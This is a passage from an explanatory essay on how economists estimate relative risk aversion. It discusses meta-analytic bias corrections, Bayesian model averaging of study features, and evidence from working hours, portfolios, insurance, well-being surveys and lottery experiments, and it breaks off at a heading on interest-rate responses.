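Corrections generally do well in simulations. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* tested corrected and uncorrected models in 81 simulated scenarios. At every level of publication bias, the most accurate model corrected for the bias and accounted for study characteristics. When bias was strong, the 95 percent intervals of the uncorrected models missed the replication result more than 15 percent of the time. But people who design simulations decide how selection works, and they often choose a form that the correction can handle.

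In 2020 Amanda Kvarven and two colleagues compared 15 meta-analyses in psychology with later replications, which several laboratories had registered in advance. The meta-analyses gave substantially larger effects than the replications, even after correction. Of the corrections, PET-PEESE came closest to the replications. Irsova, Bom and colleagues repeated the comparison with MAIVE. Over all 15 cases, MAIVE was on average slightly further from the replication results than ordinary PET-PEESE. It was closer in six of the eight cases with at least 30 estimates and a very strong link between sample size and standard errors. When they applied the same adjustment to a selection model, the results mostly got worse.

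Andrews and Kasy found better agreement on a related question. They estimated selection in experimental economics and psychology in two ways, by comparing original results with replications and by using the original results alone, and reached similar conclusions.

These comparisons all come from experiments, where the standard error depends mainly on the number of participants and the uncorrelatedness assumption is fairly plausible. Even in experiments, corrections tend to remove too little of the bias. With γ they could also remove too much, as in the three-estimate example, so we cannot infer from the record of corrections in psychology whether the true average is above or below 1.

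### Newer methods and γ

Elminejad and colleagues finished the first version of their study in 2022, before MAIVE appeared, and their 2025 version gives the same corrected means. The MAIVE paper does not report a result for γ.

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis would be easy to apply because the 1,021 estimates and standard errors are online. MAIVE would be harder because it uses the number of observations, which is not among the 30 study features that Elminejad and colleagues recorded. They recorded the number of years the data cover, so somebody would have to collect the number of observations from the 92 papers.

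Sample size may also be a poor instrument in the risk aversion data, where studies covering more years have larger standard errors (the correlation is 0.3). A short monthly series can contain more observations than a long annual one, so the pattern may not hold for the number of observations. If it did, MAIVE would not work. Irsova, Bom and colleagues had to discard 38 of 348 meta-analyses because larger samples went with larger standard errors.

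A simpler check compares the estimates with the sample sizes. In their immigration study, Kantova and colleagues calculated the correlation between the estimates and one divided by the square root of the sample size. It was 0.016, so small studies did not get systematically different results from large ones, although imprecise studies did. They concluded that authors had selected results according to their precision. A correlation near zero for γ would make it harder to argue that noisy studies report high values simply because they have less data. It would not rule out the arithmetic of ratios as an explanation, because that can make a high estimate noisy in a sample of any size.

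## Which features of a study push its estimate up or down

The corrections for finance disagree partly because high, noisy estimates could come from selective publication, poor methods or real differences between groups of people. Knowing how researchers made each estimate can help separate these explanations. Elminejad and colleagues recorded 30 features of each estimate and looked for those associated with high or low values of γ.

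### Choosing among two billion regressions

Comparing averages for one feature at a time can mislead, because features overlap. Estimates from US data average 31 and estimates from other countries average 3. But US estimates are also noisier and more often appear in finance journals. A regression that includes several features at once can separate their effects:

estimate = constant + a × standard error + b₁ × feature 1 + … + b₃₀ × feature 30 + noise

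Most features are either present or absent, such as the use of American data. For these, the coefficient b is the average difference in γ between estimates with the feature and otherwise similar estimates without it.

Including irrelevant features makes the estimated effects of the relevant ones less precise, but the results can depend on which features are left out. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2017) describes a study of capital punishment that compared only 20 reasonable models. One implied that each execution saved 21 lives, and another that it led to 64 more deaths. With the standard error and 30 features, there are 2³¹ possible regressions, or about 2.1 billion.

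Bayesian model averaging runs many of these regressions and averages their results. The weight of each regression is

weight = prior probability × marginal likelihood, divided by the sum of this product over all regressions

The prior probability is how plausible the analyst considers the regression before seeing the data. The marginal likelihood is how probable the observed data are under the regression, averaged over all the coefficient values the analyst considered possible. It rises with better fit and falls with complexity. With Elminejad and colleagues' settings and 1,021 estimates, each extra variable divides a regression's weight by about 32 unless it improves the fit, and it needs a t-ratio of about 2.6 to offset that reduction.

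A variable's posterior inclusion probability is the total weight of the regressions that include it. Suppose the only candidate variables are US data and stockholders, which gives four possible regressions. The regression with neither variable gets 5 percent of the weight, the one with only US data 10 percent, the one with only stockholders 45 percent, and the one with both 40 percent. The posterior inclusion probability of stockholders is then 85 percent. A variable's averaged effect is the weighted average of its effects across all the regressions, with zero for those that omit it. If the stockholder effect is −6 in the regression with only stockholders and −5 in the one with both, the averaged effect is −4.7.

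*The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) explains that nearly duplicate features act as proxies for one another, so a cluster of similar regressions can accumulate too much weight. *Dilution Priors* (2010), by Edward George, proposes ways to reduce the prior probability of such regressions. Elminejad and colleagues used one of these, which multiplies each regression's prior probability by the determinant of its features' correlation matrix. For two features with a correlation of r, the determinant is 1 − r². Using a long-run risk model and assuming a value for ψ have a correlation of 0.76, so a regression with just those two features keeps 42 percent of its prior probability.

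Elminejad and colleagues used an algorithm that moves from one regression to another and concentrates on those with high weights. It visited about 230,000 regressions, with an average of about nine variables each. The best regression received only about 30 percent of the weight.

### The eight variables that matter

Eight variables have a posterior inclusion probability above 0.5. As a check, Elminejad and colleagues ran an ordinary regression on these eight alone, and the last column of the table shows the results.

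| Variable | Share of estimates | Effect on γ | Posterior inclusion probability | p-value in the ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | – | +0.98 per unit | 1.000 | below 0.001 |
| Finance journal | 42% | +6.4 | 1.000 | below 0.001 |
| US data | 74% | +6.1 | 1.000 | below 0.001 |
| Epstein-Zin preferences | 90% | +5.5 | 0.991 | 0.099 |
| Nonseparable durable goods | 13% | +4.8 | 0.979 | 0.135 |
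| Quarterly data (compared with annual) | 50% | +4.5 | 0.995 | 0.009 |
| Cross-sectional data (compared with time series) | 20% | +3.4 | 0.833 | 0.026 |
| Stockholders only | 12% | −5.8 | 0.995 | 0.115 |

Epstein-Zin preferences, durable goods and stockholders have inclusion probabilities close to one in model averaging, but they are not significant at the 5 percent level in the ordinary regression. The two methods give almost the same effects but very different amounts of uncertainty. For stockholders, the standard error is 3.7 in the ordinary regression, and the corresponding figure from model averaging is 1.3.

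The likely reason is that the ordinary regression allows for correlation between estimates from the same paper, whereas standard Bayesian model averaging treats all 1,021 estimates as independent. If a feature varies mainly between papers, the effective sample size is closer to the 92 papers than to the 1,021 estimates, so the inclusion probabilities overstate the certainty about which features matter. The p-values are probably too low as well, because the researchers used the same data to choose the eight variables and to test them.

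The choice of priors matters less here than it can in general. Elminejad and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other sets of priors and got the same eight variables with similar effects. Steel warns that the weights can be sensitive to priors, and that more data does not remove the problem.

### Reasons for the effects

Noisier estimates are higher on average, even among studies with the same recorded features. An estimate with a standard error of 10 is on average 9.8 higher than one with a standard error of zero. This supports selective publication as an explanation, because differences in data and method explain less of the link once recorded features are held constant. The arithmetic of ratios could also contribute to the link.

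Estimates in finance journals are 6.4 higher than those in economics journals after controlling for the other recorded features. The raw difference is 37.5, though part of the drop comes from winsorizing. Elminejad and colleagues suggest that a few widely cited finance papers with huge estimates became benchmarks for later researchers. That would fit the idea that the two fields expect different answers, but the remaining gap may also reflect differences in method that the 30 features miss.

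The evidence on why US data give higher estimates is contradictory. Elminejad and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Néstor Gandelman and Rubén Hernández-Murillo, which found that risk aversion in the United States was relatively high for a developed country. They also cite research showing that more American households own risky assets, which suggests lower risk aversion. US shares may also have done unusually well by luck, and the resulting large equity premium would make γ look higher even if Americans were no more cautious.

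Studies with Epstein-Zin preferences give higher values than studies that separate γ from ψ in other ways, such as habits or ambiguity aversion. Elminejad and colleagues report this difference without explaining it. Plausibly, the alternatives add a second reason to avoid risky shares, so a smaller γ is enough to explain the same returns. If so, γ measures something different in each model, and the higher values need not mean that people in the Epstein-Zin studies are more cautious.

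Durable goods, such as cars and furniture, last for years. Most studies assume that the value of an extra meal does not depend on what durable goods a household owns, so they can leave durables out. Studies with nonseparable durables drop that assumption. Elminejad and colleagues point to work by Motohiro Yogo and others in which durable consumption matters for share returns and a larger share of durables in spending gives a higher γ. This better explains why durables could matter than why they should raise γ. The effect also has the highest p-value of the eight effects.

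Elminejad and colleagues don't explain why quarterly data give higher estimates. One possibility is that households take more than three months to adjust their spending after share prices fall. The covariance between spending and returns within a quarter would then understate the risk of shares and inflate the estimate of γ. But this problem should be worse in monthly data, which give estimates no higher than annual data do.

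Cross-sectional studies compare many assets or households instead of following one series over time. Average returns vary a lot between types of share, but the covariance of those returns with consumption varies little, so a large γ is needed to explain why investors demand much higher returns from some shares than from others.

Estimates are lower for stockholders for two reasons. Elminejad and colleagues stress that people who mind risk less are more likely to buy shares. Stockholders' spending also moves more closely with the market, so a smaller γ can explain the same equity premium. Mankiw and Zeldes, using 17 years of US survey data, found that the γ implied by stockholders' consumption was a third of that for all families. Elminejad and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Christopher Malloy and two colleagues, which put γ at about 15 for stockholders and 10 for the wealthiest third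 of them.

The equation for shares need not hold for households that own no shares, so including their consumption can push the estimate of γ above its true value for both shareholders and non-shareholders.

### Features that make little difference

None of the other 23 variables has an inclusion probability above 0.21. Publication in a leading journal changes the estimate by 0.001 and citations by even less, so there is no sign that the best-regarded papers reach different answers. The year of publication and the period the data cover also have almost no effect. Nor does it matter much whether researchers:

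- use the generalized method of moments, simulation or an ordinary regression
- estimate the exact Euler equation or its straight-line version
- assume a value for ψ or estimate it
- use a long-run risk model
- allow for the value of future earnings.

The lack of a difference between estimation methods is surprising, because weak instruments can greatly change estimates from the same data. But the 30 features record only which instruments researchers used, not how well they predicted the variables they were used to instrument.

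A low inclusion probability does not prove that a feature has no effect. Only 2 percent of the estimates come from experiments or similar designs. They average about 2, compared with 24 for the rest, but there are too few to tell whether the study design explains the difference. Irsova and colleagues advise against using yes-or-no variables that apply to fewer than 3 percent of estimates.

*Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) advises against this approach of averaging many weak regressions that differ only in their variables, and recommends a single model that contains all the variables. For γ, using a single model would probably change the small effects more than the eight large ones, since the ordinary regression closely reproduces the large ones.

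### The best-practice values

Elminejad and colleagues used the averaged regression to predict what a well-designed study would find without selective publication. They chose a value for each variable, multiplied it by the variable's effect, and added up the results. They set the standard error to zero and the length and date of the data to the highest values in the sample. They assumed that the study used panel data (which follow the same units over time), the exact Euler equation, Epstein-Zin preferences, an estimated ψ, instruments lagged by at least two periods, and no simulation. They also assumed that it was recent, frequently cited and published in a top journal. They set all other variables to their sample averages.

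| Setting | Predicted γ | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.7 | −7.4 to 14.8 |
| Economics | 1.2 | −10.3 to 12.7 |
| Finance | 7.2 | −3.9 to 18.2 |
| US data | 5.8 | −5.6 to 17.3 |
| European data | 1.6 | −7.1 to 10.2 |
| Stockholders | 1.5 | −6.8 to 9.8 |
| Quarterly data | 6.3 | −4.6 to 17.3 |

A 95 percent credible interval contains the true value with a probability of 95 percent, if the model and the priors are right. These intervals are too wide to settle which of the three main candidates for γ is right. All of them include 1 and 3, and all except the one for stockholders include 10. In the gamble between 50,000 and 100,000 dollars a year, a person at the top of the overall interval would accept a certain 52,600 dollars instead, while a person at the bottom enjoys risk enough to turn down a certain 92,000.

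The intervals rule out very high averages, such as the raw finance mean of 45. The economics and finance predictions may still be distinguishable, because most of their uncertainty comes from variables that have the same value in both. The difference between the two fields has a standard error of only about 1.6 in the ordinary regression.

The economics figure of 1.2 agrees with the earlier corrections but adds little support for a γ near 1. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, there is a 42 percent chance that the value is negative, which hardly any economist would accept. Excluding negative values raises the economics average to about 5 and the overall average from 3.7 to about 6. These increases show how much the low central values depend on allowing γ to be negative, but the higher averages are not better estimates, because they are high mainly due to the wide intervals.

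The straight-line correction for economics gave a much narrower interval, 0.65 to 2.06, because it weights the precise estimates near 1 most heavily. The ordinary regression weights all estimates equally and reproduces the averaged effects almost exactly, so the model averaging evidently weighted them equally too. The best-practice values also combine many uncertain effects, and they describe an unusual study, since only 4 percent of the estimates use panel data.

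### How much depends on the settings

Irsova and colleagues call the definition of best practice "to some degree, unavoidably subjective". Most of their deliberate choices concern features that barely affect γ, except for setting the standard error to zero and choosing Epstein-Zin preferences. They leave the other influential variables at their sample averages, so the overall value of 3.7 is for a blend that is 74 percent American, 42 percent finance and 12 percent stockholders. It is closer to an adjusted average of the literature than to the result of an ideal study.

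Other reasonable choices would give different estimates. Based on the regression's effects, choosing annual data would give about 1.5 instead of 3.7. Choosing habits over Epstein-Zin preferences would give −1.8, which makes no economic sense. Such values are possible because the regression applies the same effect to every study. The 5.5 gap between habits and Epstein-Zin preferences may be realistic for two high finance estimates, but it is too large for economics, where the median estimate is 1.26.

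The effects alone also do not account for the published values. Raising the share of stockholders from 12 to 100 percent should lower the overall value by about 5.1, to −1.4, but the table gives 1.5. Elminejad and colleagues do not explain what else changes between the two rows.

### Average risk aversion and differences between people

The credible intervals are for an average over studies and don't measure how much people differ, so the lower end of −7.4 does not mean that some people love risk. An overall value of 3.7 could mean that everyone has a γ of 3.7, or that half of the population has a γ of 1 and the other half 6.4.

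Narrow intervals are just as easy to misread. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of how much more heavily people weigh losses than gains. The mean was 1.96, with a 95 percent interval of 1.82 to 2.10, and few features of the studies made much difference to the estimates. The interval shows the uncertainty in the average, so individuals can still fall far outside it.

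Many estimates of γ use national consumption, which treats a country as one household. Even an accurate estimate of this kind can differ from the average person's γ. Suppose two people consume the same amount, one with a γ of 1 and the other with a γ of 10, and they can trade risks freely. The less cautious person will take on most of the risk, and together they will respond to small risks like one person with a γ of about 1.8, even though their average γ is 5.5.

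## Evidence from work, insurance, portfolios and lotteries

Elminejad and colleagues collected only estimates from the consumption Euler equation. The curvature of utility should also affect how many hours people work, how much of their wealth they put into shares, how much insurance they buy and which gambles they accept. Estimates from these decisions run from about 0.3 for laboratory lotteries to 200 or more for insurance deductibles. Much of that spread arises because studies define c in −c·u''(c)/u'(c) differently. It may be a lifetime's consumption in one study and a prize of a few dollars in another.

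### Working hours

Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, inferred γ from how people change their hours when their wages rise. If someone who lives entirely on earnings gets a 1 percent raise, an extra hour of work brings in 1 percent more dollars. But at the same hours the person is also 1 percent richer, so each dollar is worth γ percent less to them. The value of an extra hour's pay therefore changes by 1 − γ percent. Someone with a γ below 1 will work more after a raise, while someone with a γ of 10 will work much less. Labour economists have found that raises do not cause large cuts in hours, which suggests that γ is low.

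Chetty's full formula allows for unearned income and for a link between consumption and work:

γ = (1 + wl/y) × (−income elasticity / wage elasticity) ÷ [1 − (1 + y/wl) × k]

Here wl is earnings and y is unearned income. The income elasticity is the percentage change in hours when unearned income rises by one percent, and is usually negative. The wage elasticity is the percentage change in hours when the wage rises by one percent, after removing the effect of being richer. The last term, k, measures how strongly consumption and work are complements, meaning that people get more out of consumption when they work more.

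One study of married men, for example, found an income elasticity of −0.020 and a wage elasticity of 0.130. Chetty assumed the men's unearned income was half their earnings. If k is zero, γ is 3 × 0.020/0.130, or 0.46.

Complementarity between consumption and work could hide a high γ. If extra consumption makes work less unpleasant, even very risk-averse people might keep working after a raise. To estimate how large k, the measure of this complementarity, could be, Chetty looked at people who stopped working for reasons largely outside their control. Consumption fell by less than 10 percent after a job loss, food consumption fell by about 11 percent after a long-term disability, and spending fell by less than 15 percent at retirement. Incomplete insurance explains part of each fall, so Chetty took 0.15 as an upper limit for k. Setting k at 0.15 raises the estimate of γ for married men from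 0.46 to 0.60.

| Evidence | Average γ, k = 0 | Average γ, k = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Whether people work at all | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Earnings after tax reforms | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Long-run trends and comparisons of countries | 1.37 | 1.95 |
| All 33 sets of elasticities | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Twenty of the 33 sets come from a single survey of research on men's working hours. Chetty used the survey's average and counted it 20 times. The other 13 sets average 0.83 with k at zero and 1.20 with k at 0.15, so the mean near 1 does not depend on that survey.

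Chetty also argued that a γ above 2 would require raises to reduce hours more than any of the studies found. If a raise leaves hours unchanged and unearned income is half of earnings, γ is 1.5 with k at zero and 1.94 with k at 0.15. However, two of Chetty's estimates, both from comparisons of countries, reach 2.25 and 2.30 with k at 0.15. Both use the trend over the twentieth century, when American hours fell by 25 percent and real wages rose about eightfold. Chetty took this to mean an elasticity of −0.035 and doubled it to be safe. The −0.035 seems to come from dividing 25 percent by 700 percent, which is a poor approximation for such large changes. A constant elasticity would be ln 0.75 / ln 8, or about −0.14, which raises both estimates to around 2.6. The upper bound from working hours is therefore higher than Chetty's 2, but still far below 10.

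Economists cannot infer γ from working hours alone, because a more sharply curved utility function can make a person more averse to risk without changing which combination of work and consumption the person likes best. Only k contains information about choices under uncertainty. In the example with unchanged hours, a γ of 10 would require a k of 0.57, so a fully insured worker who lost a job would choose to consume about 57 percent less. Nobody has observed a drop close to that size. The argument still assumes that people maximize expected utility. Chetty concluded that something other than diminishing marginal utility must explain the much higher risk aversion that economists infer from share and insurance markets.

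### Shares and safe assets

In 1969 the economist Robert Merton worked out how much of their wealth people with power utility should hold in shares. Putting a share s of wealth into the stock market adds s times the expected excess return, or equity premium. It also adds risk, which costs the investor about ½γs²σ², where σ is the volatility of shares. The difference is largest when

s = expected excess return / (γ × σ²)

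With an excess return of 6 percent and a volatility of 18 percent, the formula gives these shares:

| γ | Share of wealth in stocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 185% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 19% |

An investor with a γ of 1 should borrow 85 cents for every dollar of their own and put all the money into shares. Very few households do this, and about four in ten American families own no shares, even through a fund or retirement account. No value of γ explains why those families own none, because the formula gives a positive holding for every γ as long as shares have a higher expected return than safe assets. Those families may find investing costly or confusing, or may not expect shares to do well.

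In 1975, Irwin Friend and Marshall Blume used this relationship in reverse to estimate γ from the portfolios of 2,100 American households. *The Decision to Buy or Sell Insurance under Constant Relative Risk Aversion* summarises their equation as setting the share of wealth in risky assets equal to the market price of risk divided by γ. For households with 200,000 to 500,000 dollars, Friend and Blume estimated γ at 2.62 when they counted only financial assets and 3.27 when they added housing and future earnings.

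The definition of wealth mattered most for poorer households. For those with 1,000 to 10,000 dollars, Friend and Blume estimated γ at 7.02 when they counted only financial assets, but 2.98 when they added the household's stake in its home. They treated a home as a risky investment, so a family with a house and a savings account looked much less risk-averse when the house was included.

Portfolio estimates also depend on the returns households expect. An investor with 62 percent in shares has a γ of 3 if they expect an excess return of 6 percent, but 1.5 if they expect 3 percent. Economists usually have to assume that people expect roughly the historical average.

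If γ is the same for rich and poor, so is the Merton share, which makes it possible to test whether γ varies with wealth. Breunig and Freestone (2019) used a survey that follows Australian households over time and, after allowing for errors in the data, could not reject a constant γ. By contrast, in *Risk Aversion and Wealth*, Paravisini and Rappoport found that investors on a person-to-person lending platform became more risk-averse after their homes lost value. The mean γ was 2.85, above the median of 1.62 because a minority of investors were much more cautious than the rest.

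### Insurance

Insurance companies charge more than they expect to pay out, so people who buy insurance lose money on average and must want the protection. In 1986 the economist George Szpiro used this to estimate γ from national insurance statistics. Under power utility, his formula for the amount of insurance that a person with wealth W buys is

I = W × (1 − λ/γ)

where λ is the loading, the amount by which premiums exceed claims, as a fraction of claims. If premiums are one and a half times claims, λ is 0.5. A person with a γ of 1 will then insure half of their wealth, a person with a γ of 2 will insure three quarters, and a person with a γ of 5 will insure 90 percent.

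Szpiro could not observe how much people had insured, but he knew total claims, which equal I times the claim rate q. Multiplying the formula by q gives

claims = q × W − (q/γ) × λW

A regression of claims on W and λW therefore gives two coefficients, q and −q/γ. Dividing the first by the second and reversing the sign gives γ. Szpiro's estimates for the United States were between about 1.2 and 1.8. He and J. F. Outreville later extended the estimates to 31 countries. Gandelman and Hernández-Murillo (2014), in *Risk Aversion at the Country Level*, report that those estimates ranged from 1 to 5 and averaged 2.89.

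National totals may be a poor measure of individual choices. Lenders require borrowers to insure their homes, and most governments require drivers to insure their cars, so part of the demand for insurance does not depend on γ.

Deductibles, the part of a claim that customers pay themselves, are a cleaner test because customers choose them freely. Justin Sydnor studied 50,000 American home insurance policies and found that a typical customer paid about 100 dollars a year to lower the deductible from 1,000 dollars to 500. Fewer than 5 percent of customers made a claim in a year, so the extra cover paid out less than 25 dollars a year on average.

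If the chance of a claim is 5 percent, a person with 100,000 dollars and a γ of 10 would pay about 27 dollars for the lower deductible. Someone who pays 100 dollars must have a γ of about 200. Such a person would refuse nearly every investment and give up almost any chance of gain to avoid a modest risk to their living standard. The customers more likely had some other reason for buying the cover.

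Other reviews have found the same pattern. According to the blog Healthcare Economist (2022), a 2014 survey by Outreville found that insurance purchases and financial choices give much higher estimates than questionnaires and television game shows.

### Reported well-being

Gandelman and Hernández-Murillo estimated γ from people's ratings of their own lives rather than from their choices. They used the 2006 Gallup World Poll, which asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. They assumed that the ratings rise in proportion to utility and that utility is a power function of household income. They then found the γ that best fitted the ratings in each country, allowing for age, sex, marital status, employment and whether people lived in a city.

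We can measure the curvature by how the ladder score changes each time income doubles. If every doubling adds the same amount, γ is 1. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, γ is 2, and if each adds twice as much, γ is 0.

One study estimated relative risk aversion from 40,655 answers in 75 countries, 52 of them developing. The estimates ranged from 0 to 3, with a mean of 0.98 and a median of 0.94. They averaged 0.92 in developed countries and 1.00 in developing countries.

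Each country's estimate is noisy because it rests on about 540 people. At the 10 percent level, the researchers could reject a γ of 2 in 53 countries, a γ of 0 in 47 and a γ of 1 in only 12. If γ were 1 everywhere, the test would still reject that value in seven or eight countries by chance. The data are thus compatible with a γ close to 1 almost everywhere, though they also leave room for modest differences between countries. The researchers dropped countries for which their procedure found no value, and they don't report how those countries might have changed the average.

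The result depends on treating the ladder as a measure of utility. If people near the top are reluctant to choose 9 or 10, the answers will level off faster than utility does, and γ will look too high. Earlier research by Richard Layard and colleagues found only a small effect of this kind. The survey also measures current income, whereas utility depends on consumption, which people can smooth by saving.

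A more basic limitation is that no one in the survey faces a risk. The method measures how fast the value of extra money falls as people have more, which Kimball and colleagues found to be only weakly related to attitudes to risk.

### Lotteries

Laboratory experiments measure attitudes to risk directly. The best-known design comes from Charles Holt and Susan Laury, who in 2002 gave participants ten choices between two lotteries. The safer lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, both had a 10 percent chance of the higher prize. This chance rose by 10 percentage points with each choice, so the riskier lottery became steadily more attractive relative to the safer one.

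The point at which a participant switches to the riskier lottery gives a range for the coefficient. Someone who cares only about the average payout will pick the safer lottery four times and then switch. Five safe choices imply a coefficient between 0.15 and 0.41, and six imply 0.41 to 0.68. At the original prizes, participants made about five safe choices on average. The average rose to about six when Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 20 and paid them in cash, and to about seven at 90 times the original prizes. A single coefficient therefore did not fit choices at different stakes, even within the same design.

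Most later experiments account for both the curvature of utility and the way people treat probabilities. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, people judge gains and losses instead of total wealth and give too much weight to unlikely outcomes. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers, covering 52,000 participants in 69 countries. The average coefficient for gains was 0.33, with a 95 percent interval of 0.31 to 0.36. If probabilities were not distorted, a person with this coefficient would value an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing at about 3.55 dollars.

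The average probability weights imply that people treat a 5 percent chance roughly like a 12 percent chance, and a 95 percent chance like 88 percent. The 0.33 therefore describes only part of people's caution. Even someone whose utility curve is almost straight can turn down a 95 percent chance of a large prize for a smaller certain one, because they overweight the 5 percent chance of missing the large prize.

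Curvature also varied with how experimenters asked the question. It was weaker when participants worked through a list of choices than when they made one choice at a time, and stronger when they picked one lottery from a menu. Together, the recorded study features explained about half of the variation in curvature. Imai and colleagues caution that experiments may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the format caused the differences.

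These estimates assume a particular formula for utility. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2026), in *Bounding risk aversion*, avoided this by asking how little a person's γ must vary to explain all of their choices. They used an earlier experiment in which 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 choices. In each choice, participants divided a budget between two accounts, usually with different prices, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to.

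If money in one account costs twice as much as in the other, an expected utility maximizer chooses amounts at which an extra euro is worth twice as much in the expensive account. A participant who puts twice as much into the cheap account behaves as if γ were 1 between those two amounts. Putting in four times as much implies a γ of 0.5, and 1.4 times as much implies a γ of 2. The method combines all 25 choices and finds the narrowest range of γ that fits them. A range of zero width means power utility fits perfectly.

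Most participants' choices did not fit expected utility exactly, so Demuynck and Hjertstrand allowed for mistakes about prices. Their results depend on how much weight they gave to keeping these mistakes small and how much to keeping the range of risk aversion narrow. When they put more weight on small mistakes, the median upper bound was 1.18 and the lower bound was zero for at least three quarters of participants. When they put most weight on a narrow range, the upper and lower bounds nearly coincided, with a median of 0.32 and a mean of 0.61. The average mistake was large in both cases, equivalent to misjudging prices by more than 20 percent.

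Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that their values are close to Chetty's 0.71. But Chetty's γ applies to a person's lifetime consumption, while theirs applies to the sums at stake in an experiment.

### From small prizes to total wealth

A coefficient over prizes and a coefficient over total wealth can describe the same person and still differ enormously. Suppose the person has wealth W and wins a prize x. Both coefficients describe the same curve, but one multiplies −u''/u' by the prize and the other by wealth plus the prize. So

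γ over total wealth = coefficient over the prize × (W + x)/x

Ordinary caution in the laboratory implies implausibly high risk aversion when economists apply the same utility curve to a person's whole wealth. With wealth of 100,000 dollars, a prize of 1,000 dollars and a prize coefficient of 0.5, γ over total wealth is 0.5 × 101, or about 50. Someone with a γ of 50 would accept a guaranteed 50,700 dollars a year over an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000. With the same wealth, the average prize coefficient of 0.33 and a prize of 20 dollars, γ is about 1,650.

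Matthew Rabin showed in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that this problem arises with any utility curve that flattens, not only with power utility. Suppose a person refuses an even chance of losing 10 dollars or gaining 11. Then the 11 dollars above their current wealth are worth no more to them in total than the 10 dollars below it, so the average dollar above is worth at most 10/11 of the average dollar below. Because the curve flattens, a dollar at the top of this 21-dollar range is also worth at most 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom.

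If the person would also refuse the bet when slightly richer, the same drop happens over the next 21 dollars, and the next. After 48 such steps, when the person is about 1,000 dollars richer, an extra dollar is worth at most about 1 percent of what it was at the start. All the money in the world above that point adds almost nothing, so no prize can make up for a moderate loss. Rabin gave many examples in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, including these:

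| A person who always refuses an even chance to | must also refuse an even chance to |
|---|---|
| lose $10 or gain $11 | lose $100 or gain any amount |
| lose $100 or gain $110 | lose $1,000 or gain any amount |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | lose $20,000 or gain any amount |

The argument also applies if the person refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. If they turn down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below 350,000 dollars, then at 340,000 they must also turn down an even chance of losing 4,000 dollars or gaining 635,670.

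Some economists reply that expected utility theory does not require people to judge gambles by their total wealth, and that a utility curve over prizes avoids the absurd predictions. This is consistent, but the curvature of such a curve is not the γ used in models of saving, taxation and share prices, because a curve that starts afresh with each gamble does not show how someone would treat a risk to their standard of living.

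Loss aversion is the usual alternative explanation. People who weigh losses more heavily than gains will refuse a small bet even if their utility curve over total wealth is nearly straight. A person with the average loss aversion of 1.96 that Brown and colleagues found will refuse an even chance of winning or losing if the loss is 100 dollars, unless the gain exceeds 196 dollars. The same person would accept a hundred such bets together if each win paid 200 dollars, because the chance of losing money overall is only about 1 in 2,300. Expected utility theory, by contrast, implies that anyone who refuses one of these bets across a wide enough range of wealth should also refuse the hundred.

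Loss aversion and probability weighting can also account for customers' choice of insurance deductibles, without a large γ. If customers treat a 5 percent chance as if it were 12 percent, the extra 500 dollars of cover feels worth about 58 dollars. If they also feel an unexpected bill as a loss but treat the premium as an ordinary expense, the cover feels worth about 115 dollars, more than the 100 they paid.

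### Putting estimates on a common base

The formula for prizes is a special case of a conversion that Meyer and Meyer applied to well-known estimates of γ. If a broad measure of a person's resources equals a narrower measure plus a fixed amount, γ for the narrower measure is γ for the broader one multiplied by the narrower measure's share of the broader one. They converted each estimate to the same base, wealth that people can freely move between assets.

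For consumption, they reasoned that about 80 percent of household income comes from work and about 20 percent from wealth. If income from work does not vary with investment returns, γ over investable wealth is a fifth of γ over consumption.

Besides Friend and Blume's portfolio estimates, they converted estimates from three other studies. David Blake inferred γ, measured over the rate of return, from British households' investments. Robert Barsky and colleagues asked 11,707 Americans about hypothetical gambles on lifetime income. George Constantinides calculated which values of γ could match share returns if people form consumption habits.

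| Study | What the reported γ applies to | Reported | Converted to investable wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend and Blume | Financial assets after tax | 2.65 | 2.21 |
| Friend and Blume | The same plus housing and future earnings | 3.27 | 2.39 |
| Blake | Rate of return | 0.23 | 4.72 |
| Barsky and colleagues | Consumption | 4 to 8 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| Constantinides | Consumption, with habits | 10.5 to 15.7 | 2.8 to 7.0 |

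Conversion reduces the ratio of the largest value to the smallest from nearly 70 to about nine. Meyer and Meyer concluded that γ over investable wealth is larger than 1 but near it, which is a loose description because most of the converted values are above 2. Their later book, *Measuring Risk Aversion*, applies the same approach to estimates that range from near zero to almost 100 and finds them much more consistent after conversion.

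The conversion brings those studies closer together, but it moves the portfolio evidence further from Chetty's estimate from working hours, a γ of about 1 over total consumption. Friend and Blume's 2.21 over investable wealth becomes about 11 over consumption if earnings are unrelated to share prices. If earnings are partly risky, as Friend and Blume assumed, their estimate for total wealth, 3.27, is the better comparison.

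Under the Merton formula, a household with a γ of 1 over all its resources should hold 185 percent of them in shares. If four fifths of those resources are safe future earnings, that is more than nine times the wealth it can invest. Limits on borrowing would cap its shareholding at about 100 percent of its investable wealth, but many families hold far less than that.

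## Syntheses of saving behaviour and of the marginal utility of income

Some meta-analyses estimate γ without data on choices between risks. They pool estimates of how much households shift consumption over time when interest rates change, or of how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises. Under power utility, the first quantity (ψ) equals 1/γ and the second equals γ, so both can be used to check the corrected mean near 1. The saving evidence implies a γ of about 3, and the most comprehensive synthesis on the value of extra money gives 1.6.

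### Responses to interest rates

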